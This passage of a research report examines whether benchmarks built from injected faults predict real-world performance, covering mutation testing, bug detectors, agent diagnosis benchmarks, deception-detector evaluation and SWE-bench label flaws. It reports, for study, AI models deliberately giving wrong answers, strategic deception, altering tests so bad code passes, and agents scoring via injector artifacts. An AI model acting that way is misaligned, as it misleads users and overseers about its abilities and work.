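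The 9.92% also depends on the tool's settings. One rule, which replaces a method's return value, produced 18,679 of the mutants, or 58%. Gay and Salahirad found that dropping the rules whose mutants were typically weakly coupled would remove 81% of all mutants, and about a quarter of the rest would be strongly coupled. The mix of mutants therefore reflects choices made by the tool's users, much like the default noise rates in AdaptFT-Bench.

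When a developer submits a change for review, Google's system displays some of the mutants that the existing tests fail to catch, to prompt the developer to write more tests. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants from six years of this practice. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed alongside it, and the less likely new mutants in that file were to survive the tests. Projects chose whether to join, so this was not a randomised experiment, though Petrović and colleagues checked several other explanations and rejected them.

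The data on those 15 million mutants show that developers wrote tests that were better at catching mutants. Petrović and colleagues studied real bugs separately, generating almost 400,000 mutants for 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 1,043 of the bugs, or roughly 70%, at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix and was caught by the tests that came with it. This is close to the earlier 73%, which is encouraging because these bugs came from one company's code in four programming languages and the earlier ones from open-source Java.

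However, the 70% is probably not the share of bugs the system would have prevented. The analysis used every mutant the tool could make on a line, while Google's developers see at most one per line and seven per file, and may ignore them. Petrović and colleagues also left out 222 bugs whose fixes affected too many tests to run. They read 50 of the uncoupled bugs and found that 23 had no suitable mutation rule. They think mutants help developers check whether they implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

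### Bug detectors trained on injected bugs

Machine learning researchers have used injected bugs to train and test models that search code for mistakes. Resemblance to real bugs matters much more here, because a model can learn whatever sets injected bugs apart from ordinary code, including traces left by the program that injected them.

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, distinguished two reasons why learned bug detectors perform worse than expected. They trained a model to find where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of the training examples were correct functions, and the rest were copies with a randomly chosen wrong variable inserted. The model was nearly perfect on a test set made the same way.

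They then replaced the injected bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub. Precision fell by 7%, and recall, the share of bugs that the model found, fell by 56%. Finally, they added a large amount of correct code to imitate how rare such bugs are in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

Recall fell even though both test sets contained only wrong-variable bugs, so error rates can differ within one kind of failure. Matching a benchmark to production by kind of failure would not have revealed this difference. Bugs inserted by choosing variables uniformly at random are evidently easier to detect than the ones programmers make. The sharp drop in precision came mainly from the rarity of bugs in real code, just as a failure detector's precision falls when failures are rare. Developers could have predicted that drop from the model's false-alarm rate and how rare bugs are, but they needed real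 bugs to discover the loss of recall.

Injected bugs were still useful for training. He and colleagues first trained a wrong-variable detector on 147,409 injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions, then on only 626 real bugs among 118,888 correct functions. Skipping either stage or mixing the two produced worse detectors. The researchers tested the detector on a set in which all the bugs were real and about as rare as in practice. Its precision on that set was close to its precision on current open-source code, or at least much closer than before. This agreement is better evidence of predictive validity than a near-perfect score on injected bugs.

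### Vulnerability detectors on real code

Detectors of security flaws have also performed much worse on real-world code than in their published results. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a literature review, describes experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues with several widely used detectors. One of them, VulDeePecker, had a published precision of 87% but only 11% on real-world code. Retraining it on real code raised this only to 18%. Across the detectors, performance fell by about 70% without retraining and by about 54% with it. Retraining recovered only a small part of the loss, so unrealistic training data can't be the whole explanation.

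In *It Only Gets Worse* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues retested seven leading vulnerability detectors and concluded that they need improvement before anyone uses them on real software. They also read more than 500 code samples to see why detectors found some flaws and missed others. In one pair, the samples had the same type of memory error and nearly the same structure, but the data reached the faulty line by different routes, and the detector caught only one of the errors. Changing a single feature of this sort improved recall for all seven detectors, by as much as 35%. A test set could therefore contain every official type of vulnerability in the right proportions and still give the wrong detection rate.

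General-purpose language models have shown the same difference. *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Juliet, a collection of synthetic flawed programs, and on CVEfixes, a collection of real ones. Models were accurate on the tidy synthetic code but performed poorly on the more varied real code. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how large the gap is for current ones.

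Training on more real code may help, but it is hard to separate this effect from that of having more data of any kind. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector trained on 33,360 Juliet samples plus increasing amounts of real code, up to 419,164 real samples. The detector's learning curves improved as the share of real code rose, but the training set also grew to more than 13 times its original size.

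In the most optimistic recent result, from *Data and Context Matter* (2025), two detectors lost only 4–6% when they moved from the BigVul vulnerability dataset to PrimeVul, which they had not seen. An earlier benchmark study had found losses of over 40% for the same move. *Data and Context Matter* attributes the improvement to cleaner, more diverse training data and models that can read longer stretches of code. Large drops are evidently not inevitable, but both datasets contain collected flaws, so the result doesn't show that a good score on injected flaws would carry over to real ones.

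Any transfer test improves on common practice. According to *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), most earlier studies trained and tested on parts of a single dataset, which makes it hard to tell whether a detector has learned anything general.

### Injected and natural faults in data pipelines

*DataTrace* extends the comparison to current AI agents. Its tasks involve data pipelines, chains of steps that turn raw records into reports. In one task, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million, though no step has raised an error. The cause is three steps earlier, where the pipeline applies the previous day's exchange rates. The agent must name the object at fault, and can inspect tables, run queries and read logs to find it.

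For natural incidents, the developers took complaints that database users had posted along with the faulty queries they had written. In one, the user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. The developers added each query as a report to an otherwise clean pipeline, so the mistake and the complaint came from a real user but the pipeline around them was artificial.

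They ran two comparisons, each with three models. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model named the right object.

| Comparison | Model | Injected faults | Natural incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural incidents | GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| 40 natural incidents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 5.0% |
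| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 0.0% |

The order was the same on the larger set of incidents with newer models as in the smaller comparison described earlier. In that smaller comparison, injected and natural faults had no family in common (a total-variation distance of 1.0). The injected faults included duplicated keys, missing values and renamed columns, and many of them produced an explicit error.

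Success rates on injected faults did not carry over to natural incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 31% of the injected faults but 3% of the natural incidents, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's failure rate rose from 59% to 95%. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, no single correction factor could turn the injected-fault results into accurate forecasts for both models. The gap between models also changed, with GPT-5 mini beating GPT-4o mini by 8 points on injected faults and by 35 on natural ones.

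The models also made different mistakes on injected and natural faults. On injected faults in the smaller comparison, they tended to stop too early and picked something between the true cause and the visible symptom. None of their wrong answers on natural incidents was of that type. Instead, they identified the source data further upstream, or something unrelated, as the cause when the fault was in the report itself. Training an agent to search further upstream to correct its failures on injected faults could therefore make it worse on natural ones.

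Some of these differences may come from the form of the task. In the natural cases, only the user's complaint explained what the report should contain, and every model read it. With injected faults, the incident report was an optional clue that the models almost never opened. The right answer in every natural case was also a report built from a user's query. Because the fault, the clues and the kind of answer all vary together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

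Whether a model finds a fault can depend as much on the surrounding system as on the fault itself. GPT-5 found every injected fault in two small hand-built projects, with ten attempts at each, and 60% in a more elaborate hand-built project. Another experiment included 34 pipelines adapted from real business software, each with between 24 and 100 components. GPT-5 explored these only a little before giving up, and found none of the faults. Success at finding a realistic fault in a toy system may therefore be a poor predictor of success at finding the same fault in a large one.

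### Diagnosing incidents in cloud services

Many online services consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. When customers can't pay, the cause may be a database several services away. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, compared 21 automatic methods for tracing such failures to their causes. They warn that performance on synthetic datasets may not accurately reflect performance in real systems.

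The "real" systems in this field are usually demonstration applications without real users. Researchers deploy these applications themselves and record what happens when something breaks. Pham (2026) describes them as benchmark microservice systems in *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same evaluation. The evaluation therefore covers the step from simulated measurements to a running test system, but not the step from there to incidents at a company with real customers. If results become unreliable at the first step, they are unlikely to become more reliable at the second.

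*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same fault injected into a running system can differ in severity, duration and reach from one run to the next, depending on what else the system is doing. Two agents tested in separate runs may therefore face problems of different difficulty. To avoid this, the benchmark injects each fault once, records what the diagnostic tools would report, and replays those records to every agent. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it removes variation that an engineer on call would have to deal with.

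*Cloud-OpsBench* contains 754 such cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications. It takes these types from technical documentation, developer forums and earlier research. These sources support the claim that such faults occur, as the bug reports behind *AgentRobustBench* do, but they can't show how often. Across eleven language models, the average score was 0.59 on one application and 0.49 on the other. Because scores can differ this much between systems, a single figure for "accuracy at diagnosing cloud incidents" means little without the name of the system tested.

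### How far a preserved order can be trusted

Mutation scores and *DataTrace* both suggest that injected faults can rank test suites or agents correctly without reproducing the rates or kinds of real faults. This is probably because the same broad ability helps with both injected and real faults. A thorough test suite checks boundary cases and a capable agent reads code carefully, whichever type of fault is present. If so, the ranking should hold when the candidates differ greatly in that ability and become unreliable when their abilities are similar.

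*DataTrace* has compared rankings on injected faults and natural incidents only for models that were easy to tell apart on the injected faults. The three newer models were more than 20 points apart on those faults, so almost any sensible test might have ranked them the same way. *DataTrace* did not include Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 64.1% and 63.3% on the injected faults, in the comparison with natural incidents. The order of the bottom two models on natural incidents is also uncertain, because DeepSeek V4 Flash solved two out of 40 and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none. If the two models were equally good, both successes would go to DeepSeek by chance about one time in four.

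The models' ranking was also less stable across types of injected fault than the overall scores suggest. When only correct answers backed by enough evidence were counted, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every duplicate-key fault and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none, but on renamed columns Gemini led by 15% to 8%. That difference may be chance, but a benchmark made by injecting mostly renamed columns could have reversed the order of the best and worst models on the leaderboard. In the experiment that included the 34 business pipelines, GPT-5 mini solved four of the 43 cases and the larger GPT-5 solved three.

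Developers usually have to choose between models that perform similarly, so this comparison matters most to them, but it would take many more natural incidents. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two models that each succeed about half the time, a team would need roughly 400 incidents per model. Testing both models on the same incidents would reduce that number if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

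## What is lost when the label is known in advance

Real incidents are expensive to collect, partly because someone has to work out afterwards what went wrong in each one. Developers can skip that work by injecting the fault themselves, but doing so can leave clues in the test that no real failure has. Injecting faults also favours clear-cut cases and hides how hard it can be to tell whether a failure happened at all.

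### Clues left by the injector

ITBench is a benchmark of IT-operations tasks for AI agents. In some tasks, the agent gets an archived snapshot of a faulty system and has to name the cause of the fault. The system runs on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. A tool called ChaosMesh injects some of the faults by placing an object in the system. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, point out that this object stays in the evidence and that the answer key names it as the root cause. An agent can therefore get full marks by finding the object, which would not exist in a real failure.

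Kuvshinova and Jin discovered this while auditing their own agent. On 19 snapshots, its F1 score for naming the cause was 0.95, up from 0.68 for an earlier version, but its score for locating the first affected service stayed at 0.53. When they removed hints about particular kinds of fault from its instructions, the score for naming the cause fell to 0.70, so the hints accounted for nearly all the improvement. The exceptions were five ChaosMesh cases, none of which the earlier version had solved and all of which the new one solved with or without hints. They treat this as evidence that the agent can pick out an injector object, which is much less useful than working back from symptoms to a hidden cause.

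They then hid the injector objects and made the first affected service the right answer. The agent located that service in eight of 12 ChaosMesh snapshots and got a perfect score for naming the cause in five. These results suggest that the agent has some diagnostic ability without the clue. The fall from five out of five to five out of 12 doesn't reliably measure how much the clue helped, because the second test had more cases, a different answer key and a modified agent, and they ran it only once.

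The field that lists each perturbation in AdaptFT-Bench's logs is a similar clue, but developers could delete it. Other clues are harder to remove. *CatchBench* (2026) plants known faults in records of real agent runs and tests whether a detector can locate them. The kinds of fault are realistic, since each corresponds to a documented way that agents fail. But when the developers ran a diagnostic for traces of the injection, it singled out all 188 planted faults and flagged none of the 188 matching clean runs, so the benchmark failed the check by its own standard. A detector could get a perfect score by learning to recognise the injection, without learning anything about how agents fail.

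Some developers separate the injection from the evidence more carefully. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), software inserts faults at the boundary between an agent and its tools without changing the agent's logic, and stores the record of each fault separately. Wang and colleagues likewise hide the plan behind each Cloud-OpsBench fault from the agent and don't accept it as evidence. These precautions prevent the obvious leak, but an artificially corrupted tool response may still differ from what a real tool would produce, so a check like the one in *CatchBench* is still worth running.

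### Faults injected too close together

Injected faults can also contaminate one another. In OpenRCA, another diagnostic benchmark, an agent gets a half-hour window of measurements and logs from a failing system and has to name one or more of the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, checked the timing of 70 faults in one of the benchmark's test systems. The median gap between injections was 26.6 minutes, and 41 of the 69 gaps were shorter than the window. Many windows therefore contain evidence of a neighbouring fault.

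This could mislead an agent that follows the sensible-looking rule of suspecting the earliest anomaly because later ones may only be its consequences. Gopal and Krishnan's agent had this rule in its instructions and solved 11 of 78 cases (14.1%) on a second test system. When they deleted only this rule, the agent solved 19 (24.4%). The share of its answers that placed the start of the fault at the very edge of the window fell from 53% to 15%, and the median timing error fell from 700 seconds to 34.

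These results fit the explanation that leftovers from the previous fault had misled the agent, but Gopal and Krishnan did not test it. They measured the spacing on one system and removed the rule on the other. They also ran the comparison only once. Deleting the rule fixed 11 cases and broke three, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the deletion made no difference.

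If they are right about the cause, a developer who trusted the benchmark would reject a rule that might work well at a company where faults occur days apart.

*TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a way to avoid leftovers from earlier trials. Each trial runs in a fresh namespace, an isolated area of Kubernetes. The program injects one fault, waits 90 seconds and searches only the logs written since the injection. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it requires knowing when the fault began, which engineers usually have to work out. Gopal and Krishnan's tests of BARO, a statistical method that needs a start time, suggest how much this knowledge helps. BARO had the right component among its top three suspects in 20.0% of cases when given the true start time, compared with 11.4% when given the middle of the window.

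### Severe cases and healthy controls

People who create failures deliberately tend to produce recognisable ones. Kubernetes can repair some faults by itself, so Wang and colleagues check that each injected fault has taken effect and reject cases that still fail the check after three corrections. This check makes their labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes some of the faint or intermittent faults that would be hardest to diagnose.

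Medical researchers have measured the effect of this kind of selection. To evaluate a test for an illness, they can try it on everyone who arrives at a clinic with symptoms of it, or they can use a case-control design, which compares patients already known to be ill with a separate group of people who are not. The case-control design is often quicker, but it can overstate the test's accuracy, because the known patients may be more severely ill and so easier to detect, and healthy volunteers are less likely to have other conditions that cause false positives.

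The usual way to express the effect starts from the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines a test's sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}$$

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Researchers compare two study designs by dividing the ratio from the first by the ratio from the second. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a result above 1 means the first design makes tests look better than they are.

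Lijmer and colleagues (1999) compared evaluations of 218 tests and found that case-control designs tripled the odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Rutjes and colleagues (2006) examined 487 other studies and found that designs using severe cases and healthy controls multiplied it by 4.9. The threefold estimate is much stronger evidence, because only five studies in the 2006 analysis had such a design and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. If a test is really 80% sensitive and 80% specific, tripling the odds ratio would make both figures appear to be about 87%.

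A few points matter a good deal when failures are rare. Take the earlier example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and suppose that its developers measured both on constructed cases that inflated the odds ratio threefold. If the inflation affected both figures equally, the real ones would be about 92%. With failures in 1% of conversations, only about 10% of the detector's flags would be right, instead of 16%. (The threefold figure comes from medicine, and nobody has shown that it applies to AI systems.)

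A later review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, also found consistent evidence for an effect of case-control design. The biases it covered generally affected sensitivity more than specificity. The learned bug detectors described earlier followed the same pattern, since switching from injected bugs to real ones reduced recall far more than precision.

The size of the effect varies between tests. Rutjes and colleagues found severe inflation in a test for bacterial infection and much less in an alcohol questionnaire. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with obvious control groups made no material difference. But only five studies remained, and sensitivity across them could plausibly have been anywhere from 59% to 92%, so the review could easily have missed a moderate effect.

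Real cases don't fully solve the problem if someone picks them by hand. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had odds ratios about 1.5 times as high as studies that did. An AI team that fills its test set with memorable failures from its own logs may be making the same mistake. Labelling every hundredth conversation, including the dull and doubtful ones, would avoid it.

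### Deciding whether anything went wrong

A team that labels every hundredth conversation has to decide whether each one was a failure. Suppose a customer of the router shop writes, "Will this work with my old one?" The shop's benchmark would require the chatbot to ask for the missing detail. On the website, the chatbot might reply that the router works with almost any older model, and the customer might be happy with that. One reviewer would call the reply helpful, while another would call it a failure because "my old one" could have meant a modem. When the engineers built their test question by deleting a model number, they decided in advance that the chatbot should ask for it, so reviewers never had to debate the label.

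Experts who know the true cause of an incident can still disagree about whether an AI agent had enough evidence to find it. Gopal and Krishnan asked two site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, to review a sample of 30 judgements about their agent's mistakes. The engineers could see the true cause of each incident and had to decide whether the data contained enough evidence to reach it. Their agreement was 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Whether the agent should have found the cause is therefore partly a matter of opinion, but a score based only on the injected fault counts a missed cause as a mistake either way.

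Other outcomes take a long time to appear. To learn whether tests of memory and thinking can predict dementia, researchers have to follow people with mild impairment and see who develops it. *Neuropsychological Measures that Predict Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment* brings together 28 such studies. A chatbot's mistakes usually appear sooner, but can still take weeks. Advice to replace a cable can look right to a reviewer at first, and the shop may learn it was wrong only when the customer returns the router. A customer who never writes again may have fixed the problem or given up.

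The benchmark's label is available immediately because it depends on the stored answer, not on what happened to the customer. But a team that labels real conversations after one day has a similar problem, since it will mostly find failures that show up quickly.

### When building the case does not settle the label

A program that swaps two letters has made a typo, whatever the chatbot does next. A prompt that tempts a model to lie has only created an opportunity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is why researchers lack trustworthy examples of strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a reply as deceptive, they need to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. (They use "belief" in a modest sense. A model has a belief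 to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour.)

Sometimes a reply that looks deceptive is just a trained reflex. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, but such a model is probably not trying to convince Alice of anything.

In other cases the model may be playing a role. One prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK counts as dishonest, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about such prompts, most of the models described them as implausible.

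A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. A test that compares Gemini's reply with its usual answer would label the reply a lie, but the researchers think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was.

Automatic labels can go wrong in more obvious ways. In an early version of another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses and adds that a correct answer will help to create a bioweapon. If the model gets the question wrong but would have got it right without the threat, the test labels the reply as deceptive. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The test would label such a reply as deceptive even though the model had told the user that the answer was wrong.

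Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. They accept that the label is generally unambiguous when a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But labelling from written reasoning alone would mark all unstated deception as honest, so a detector tested this way might recognise only stated deception. Collecting examples from ordinary use doesn't solve the labelling problem either, because behaviour there often has more possible explanations than in a controlled test. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, and in targets that developers can define by behaviour, such as altering a software test so that bad code passes.

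Deception detectors may still work. Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently check. Most of their new experiments used Google's models from 2025, and they warn that a test that suits one model may not suit another. For deception, real traffic is no substitute for constructed cases, because the label is uncertain in both.

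### Answer keys that reject correct answers

Programming benchmarks still fix the answer key before any model runs, though they look much safer because software can grade the code by running tests. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, not from injected bugs. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. A model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original fix and checks that nothing else has broken.

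OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. For instance, one task asked for better diagrams of Python code, and its tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had left out, such as two extra bugs in a task whose description covered only one.

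The Decoder, a technology news site, mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The figure refers to 82 of the 138 audited tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit a test on which its rivals look good. That is a fair point, but the published examples are easy to check, and the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit started from tasks that a model had failed, so it is poor evidence about the opposite error, in which tests accept code that doesn't work.

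Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If a model fails 60% of the tasks, the 82 flawed tasks can account for at most 27% of its failures. The best model at the time of the audit scored 80.9%, and the flawed tasks could account for up to 86% of its failures. A developer who studied those failures to decide what to fix next might have been looking mostly at labelling errors.

Bad tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the project had added such a parameter. Passing that task is evidence that the model had seen the project's history, but is only weak evidence of programming skill.

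One advantage of fixed labels is that people can go back and inspect them. OpenAI could show the same 138 tasks to one engineer after another, and once someone corrects a bad test, developers can rescore every model that was run on it. But OpenAI says that finding these problems took several extensive rounds of human labelling.

### Why a company with plenty of real data built its own cases

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, which millions of teachers use. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026), by the team that monitors these tools, makes a practical case for constructed labels. The team uses grading models to detect failures such as mishandling a student in crisis, stating false facts or giving away too much of an answer. It found that such failures are too rare in production to measure directly. If one of them occurred once in 100,000 replies (an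 invented rate), someone would have to judge about 1.2 million randomly chosen replies to find 12 examples.

The team therefore built two synthetic sets. One contains 2,482 varied edge cases and measures how often the graders flag a case. The other contains 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each of 21 graders, and checks that the graders still catch them. The team then made the graders less likely to flag a case. For 16 of them, a case now counts as a failure only if the same model fails it in all of several runs. The team also gave many of the graders new instructions to fail a reply only when the problem is clear or runs throughout it.

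Flags on the edge cases dropped from 4,002 to 88. The number that the team confirmed as real failures rose from 24 to 43, or from 0.6% to 48.9% of flags. All 21 graders caught every severe case. Without the severe set, the team could not have told whether the graders flagged less because they had become more accurate or because they had stopped working. A random sample of production replies would have contained too few severe failures to help.

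Even so, the severe set has the same weakness as a medical study of severely ill patients. The team dropped borderline cases from it and told many of the graders to let borderline replies pass, so a perfect score is no evidence about moderate failures. A score of 12 out of 12 is also compatible with a true capture rate of about 74%. Rohlfs and colleagues chose their settings on the same edge cases they used to report results, and they acknowledge that synthetic cases may underrepresent contested or culturally specific failures.

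### Errors in judged labels

MagicSchool's experience also shows why judged labels shouldn't be treated as the truth. Before the changes, its graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined every failure and did not confirm 94% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The upgrade would not have changed a fixed answer key, but with a model as the grader, the team had to investigate before it could be sure that only the measurement had changed.

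The second model could also have been wrong, but the team's check of the 4,002 flags on synthetic cases supports its findings, since 99.4% of those flags were false alarms. A bigger problem is that the second model reviewed only recorded failures, so it missed any real failure that the first grader had passed.

Uneven checking of this kind has a measurable effect in medicine. Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 2.2 times as high in studies that used different methods to verify positive and negative results, and 1.3 times as high when the verifiers already knew the test result. A team that wants to measure how good its grader is, or correct a failure rate for the grader's mistakes, therefore needs people to review some of the passes as well as the flags, without seeing the grader's verdict.

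MagicSchool also introduced five broader graders to catch kinds of failure that the specific ones did not anticipate. Each had to check a reply against a long and changing list of instructions. Even their best versions flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the edge cases, compared with a median of 0.04% for the 21 specific graders, and the team decided that they were not worth further work. It now prefers to choose the most important instructions in advance and build a grader for each. This should produce few enough flags for people to read, but the graders are unlikely to catch a failure that nobody thought of.

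## Deployed systems whose benchmark results can be checked against use

The most direct check on a benchmark is to record a model's score before release and then measure what happens when people use it. Few organisations publish both results. The best records come from companies that run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version so that a busy season or an advertising campaign affects both groups alike.

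### Replacing models at Booking.com

The best-known comparison comes from the travel website Booking.com. In *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez describe what the company learned from about 150 models it had deployed to customers. They examined 23 cases in which a new model competed with one that had already succeeded in a trial. For each case, they compared the relative change in an offline score with the relative change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who make a booking.

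The offline score for classifiers was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (random guessing gives 0.5). For rankers it was mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top. Most of the new models scored higher offline than the old ones, but Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between the offline gain and the business gain.

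With 23 cases, the 90% interval for that correlation is about −0.44 to 0.26, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. The comparison also includes only models good enough to be serious candidates. If Booking.com had released some models that answered at random, their offline scores and bookings would presumably both have been very low, and the correlation would have been much higher. Bernardi and colleagues likewise treat offline performance as a health check. A bad offline score is a good reason to reject a model, but among decent models the size of an offline improvement does little to predict its value.

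*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* suggests several reasons why a model that scores better may not increase bookings. A product that a team has improved for years may have little value left to gain. The new model may also agree with the old one so often that few customers see any difference. Motohashi (2019) gives an example in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides explaining the paper. Suppose the old model is right 80% of the time, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two then differ in only about 15% of cases, and any effect on bookings has to come from those.

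Some models also over-optimized the wrong measure, such as clicks instead of bookings. One learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare, but having so many near-identical options led fewer of them to book. Very accurate predictions could also unsettle people. Offline tests did not measure speed, although the company found that making its site about 30% slower reduced conversions by about 0.5%.

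### A case where offline tests forecast well

Offline results matched online performance much better in Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models. They measured online performance by interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list for the same customer and counts the purchases from each model's results. For the offline test, they replayed about two million real queries shortly after customers typed them and scored each model on whether it ranked the purchased products near the top.

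In 101 of the pairs, one model was significantly better online, and the best offline scores favoured the same model in 98 of those (97%). They agreed with the online result in only nine of the 13 pairs without a significant online difference, but lower agreement is expected there because the online result itself may be due to chance.

The forecast depended heavily on the label used to define a good result. When the researchers kept the same models and queries and changed only the label, from actual purchases to estimated purchase probabilities, agreement on the 101 pairs fell by about 20 points or more, to between 66% and 78%.

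Interleaving is a substitute for an A/B test, and the two can disagree. *Continuous Attribution of Episodical Outcomes for More Efficient and Targeted Online Measurement* (2022), which studies searches for places to stay, reports 89% agreement between them and calls that very high. If Amazon's figure were similar and the errors were independent, the offline scores would agree with an A/B test about 87% of the time. That would still be a good forecast, but it predicts only which model is better and relies on fresh traffic and recorded purchases, so it is weak support for a fixed set of constructed questions.

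### Offline scores for language models

Companies that build products on language models often check their automatic graders against people. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, argues that companies deciding what to release should instead check whether changes that raise the grader's score also tend to improve what customers do. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy and shows that it is logically independent of agreement on individual cases. Suppose the router shop's grader agrees with human reviewers on nearly every reply, and the shop changes its chatbot to give longer, more thorough answers. The grader's scores rise, and so would the reviewers', but customers in a hurry may stop reading and phone the shop instead.

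Past trials can show whether offline results predict online results, but noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the measured effects is noise, both offline and online, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. Noise may partly explain the weak relationship in Booking.com's result. Schultzberg's method subtracts the estimated noise and then sorts proposed changes into those a team can release, those it can drop and those it must test on users.

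Schultzberg tried the method on 183 interventions from an archive of randomised tests by the news website Upworthy. Both sets of measurements were precise, so noise can't explain the weak relationship between them, and the method sent every change to an A/B test. Upworthy was testing ways to present its articles, not new language models, so the relationship may also be weak for chatbots, but this result can't be used to estimate its strength. Schultzberg adds that a team has to keep testing a random sample of the changes it feels sure about, because otherwise it can't notice if the relationship breaks down.

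GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, provides a more direct test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline benchmark scores with the results of online experiments, each measured against its own control group, in two phases of development. The rank correlation between one offline score and the number of suggestions users dismissed could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase, and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the other. The relationship between how often a model proposed no edit and an online measure changed sign between phases. The developers conclude that their results suggest hypotheses but don't show that any offline score can rank models by online performance. Even a company with many users may have too few candidate models to establish such a relationship, because each model supplies only one data point.

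The most favourable recent figures concern product strategies rather than models. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model scored proposed strategies without access to experiments dated after each proposal. Its correctness scores correlated with the A/B results at 0.74 and had an AUC of 0.88, which means a strategy that worked would outscore one that failed about 88% of the time. Correctness had the highest correlation of the five qualities scored. A separate overall score did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.67 and an AUC of 0.87.

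### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers would accept

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the opposite error on the same benchmark, which is tests that accept inadequate code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. They decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether an AI or a person had written it.

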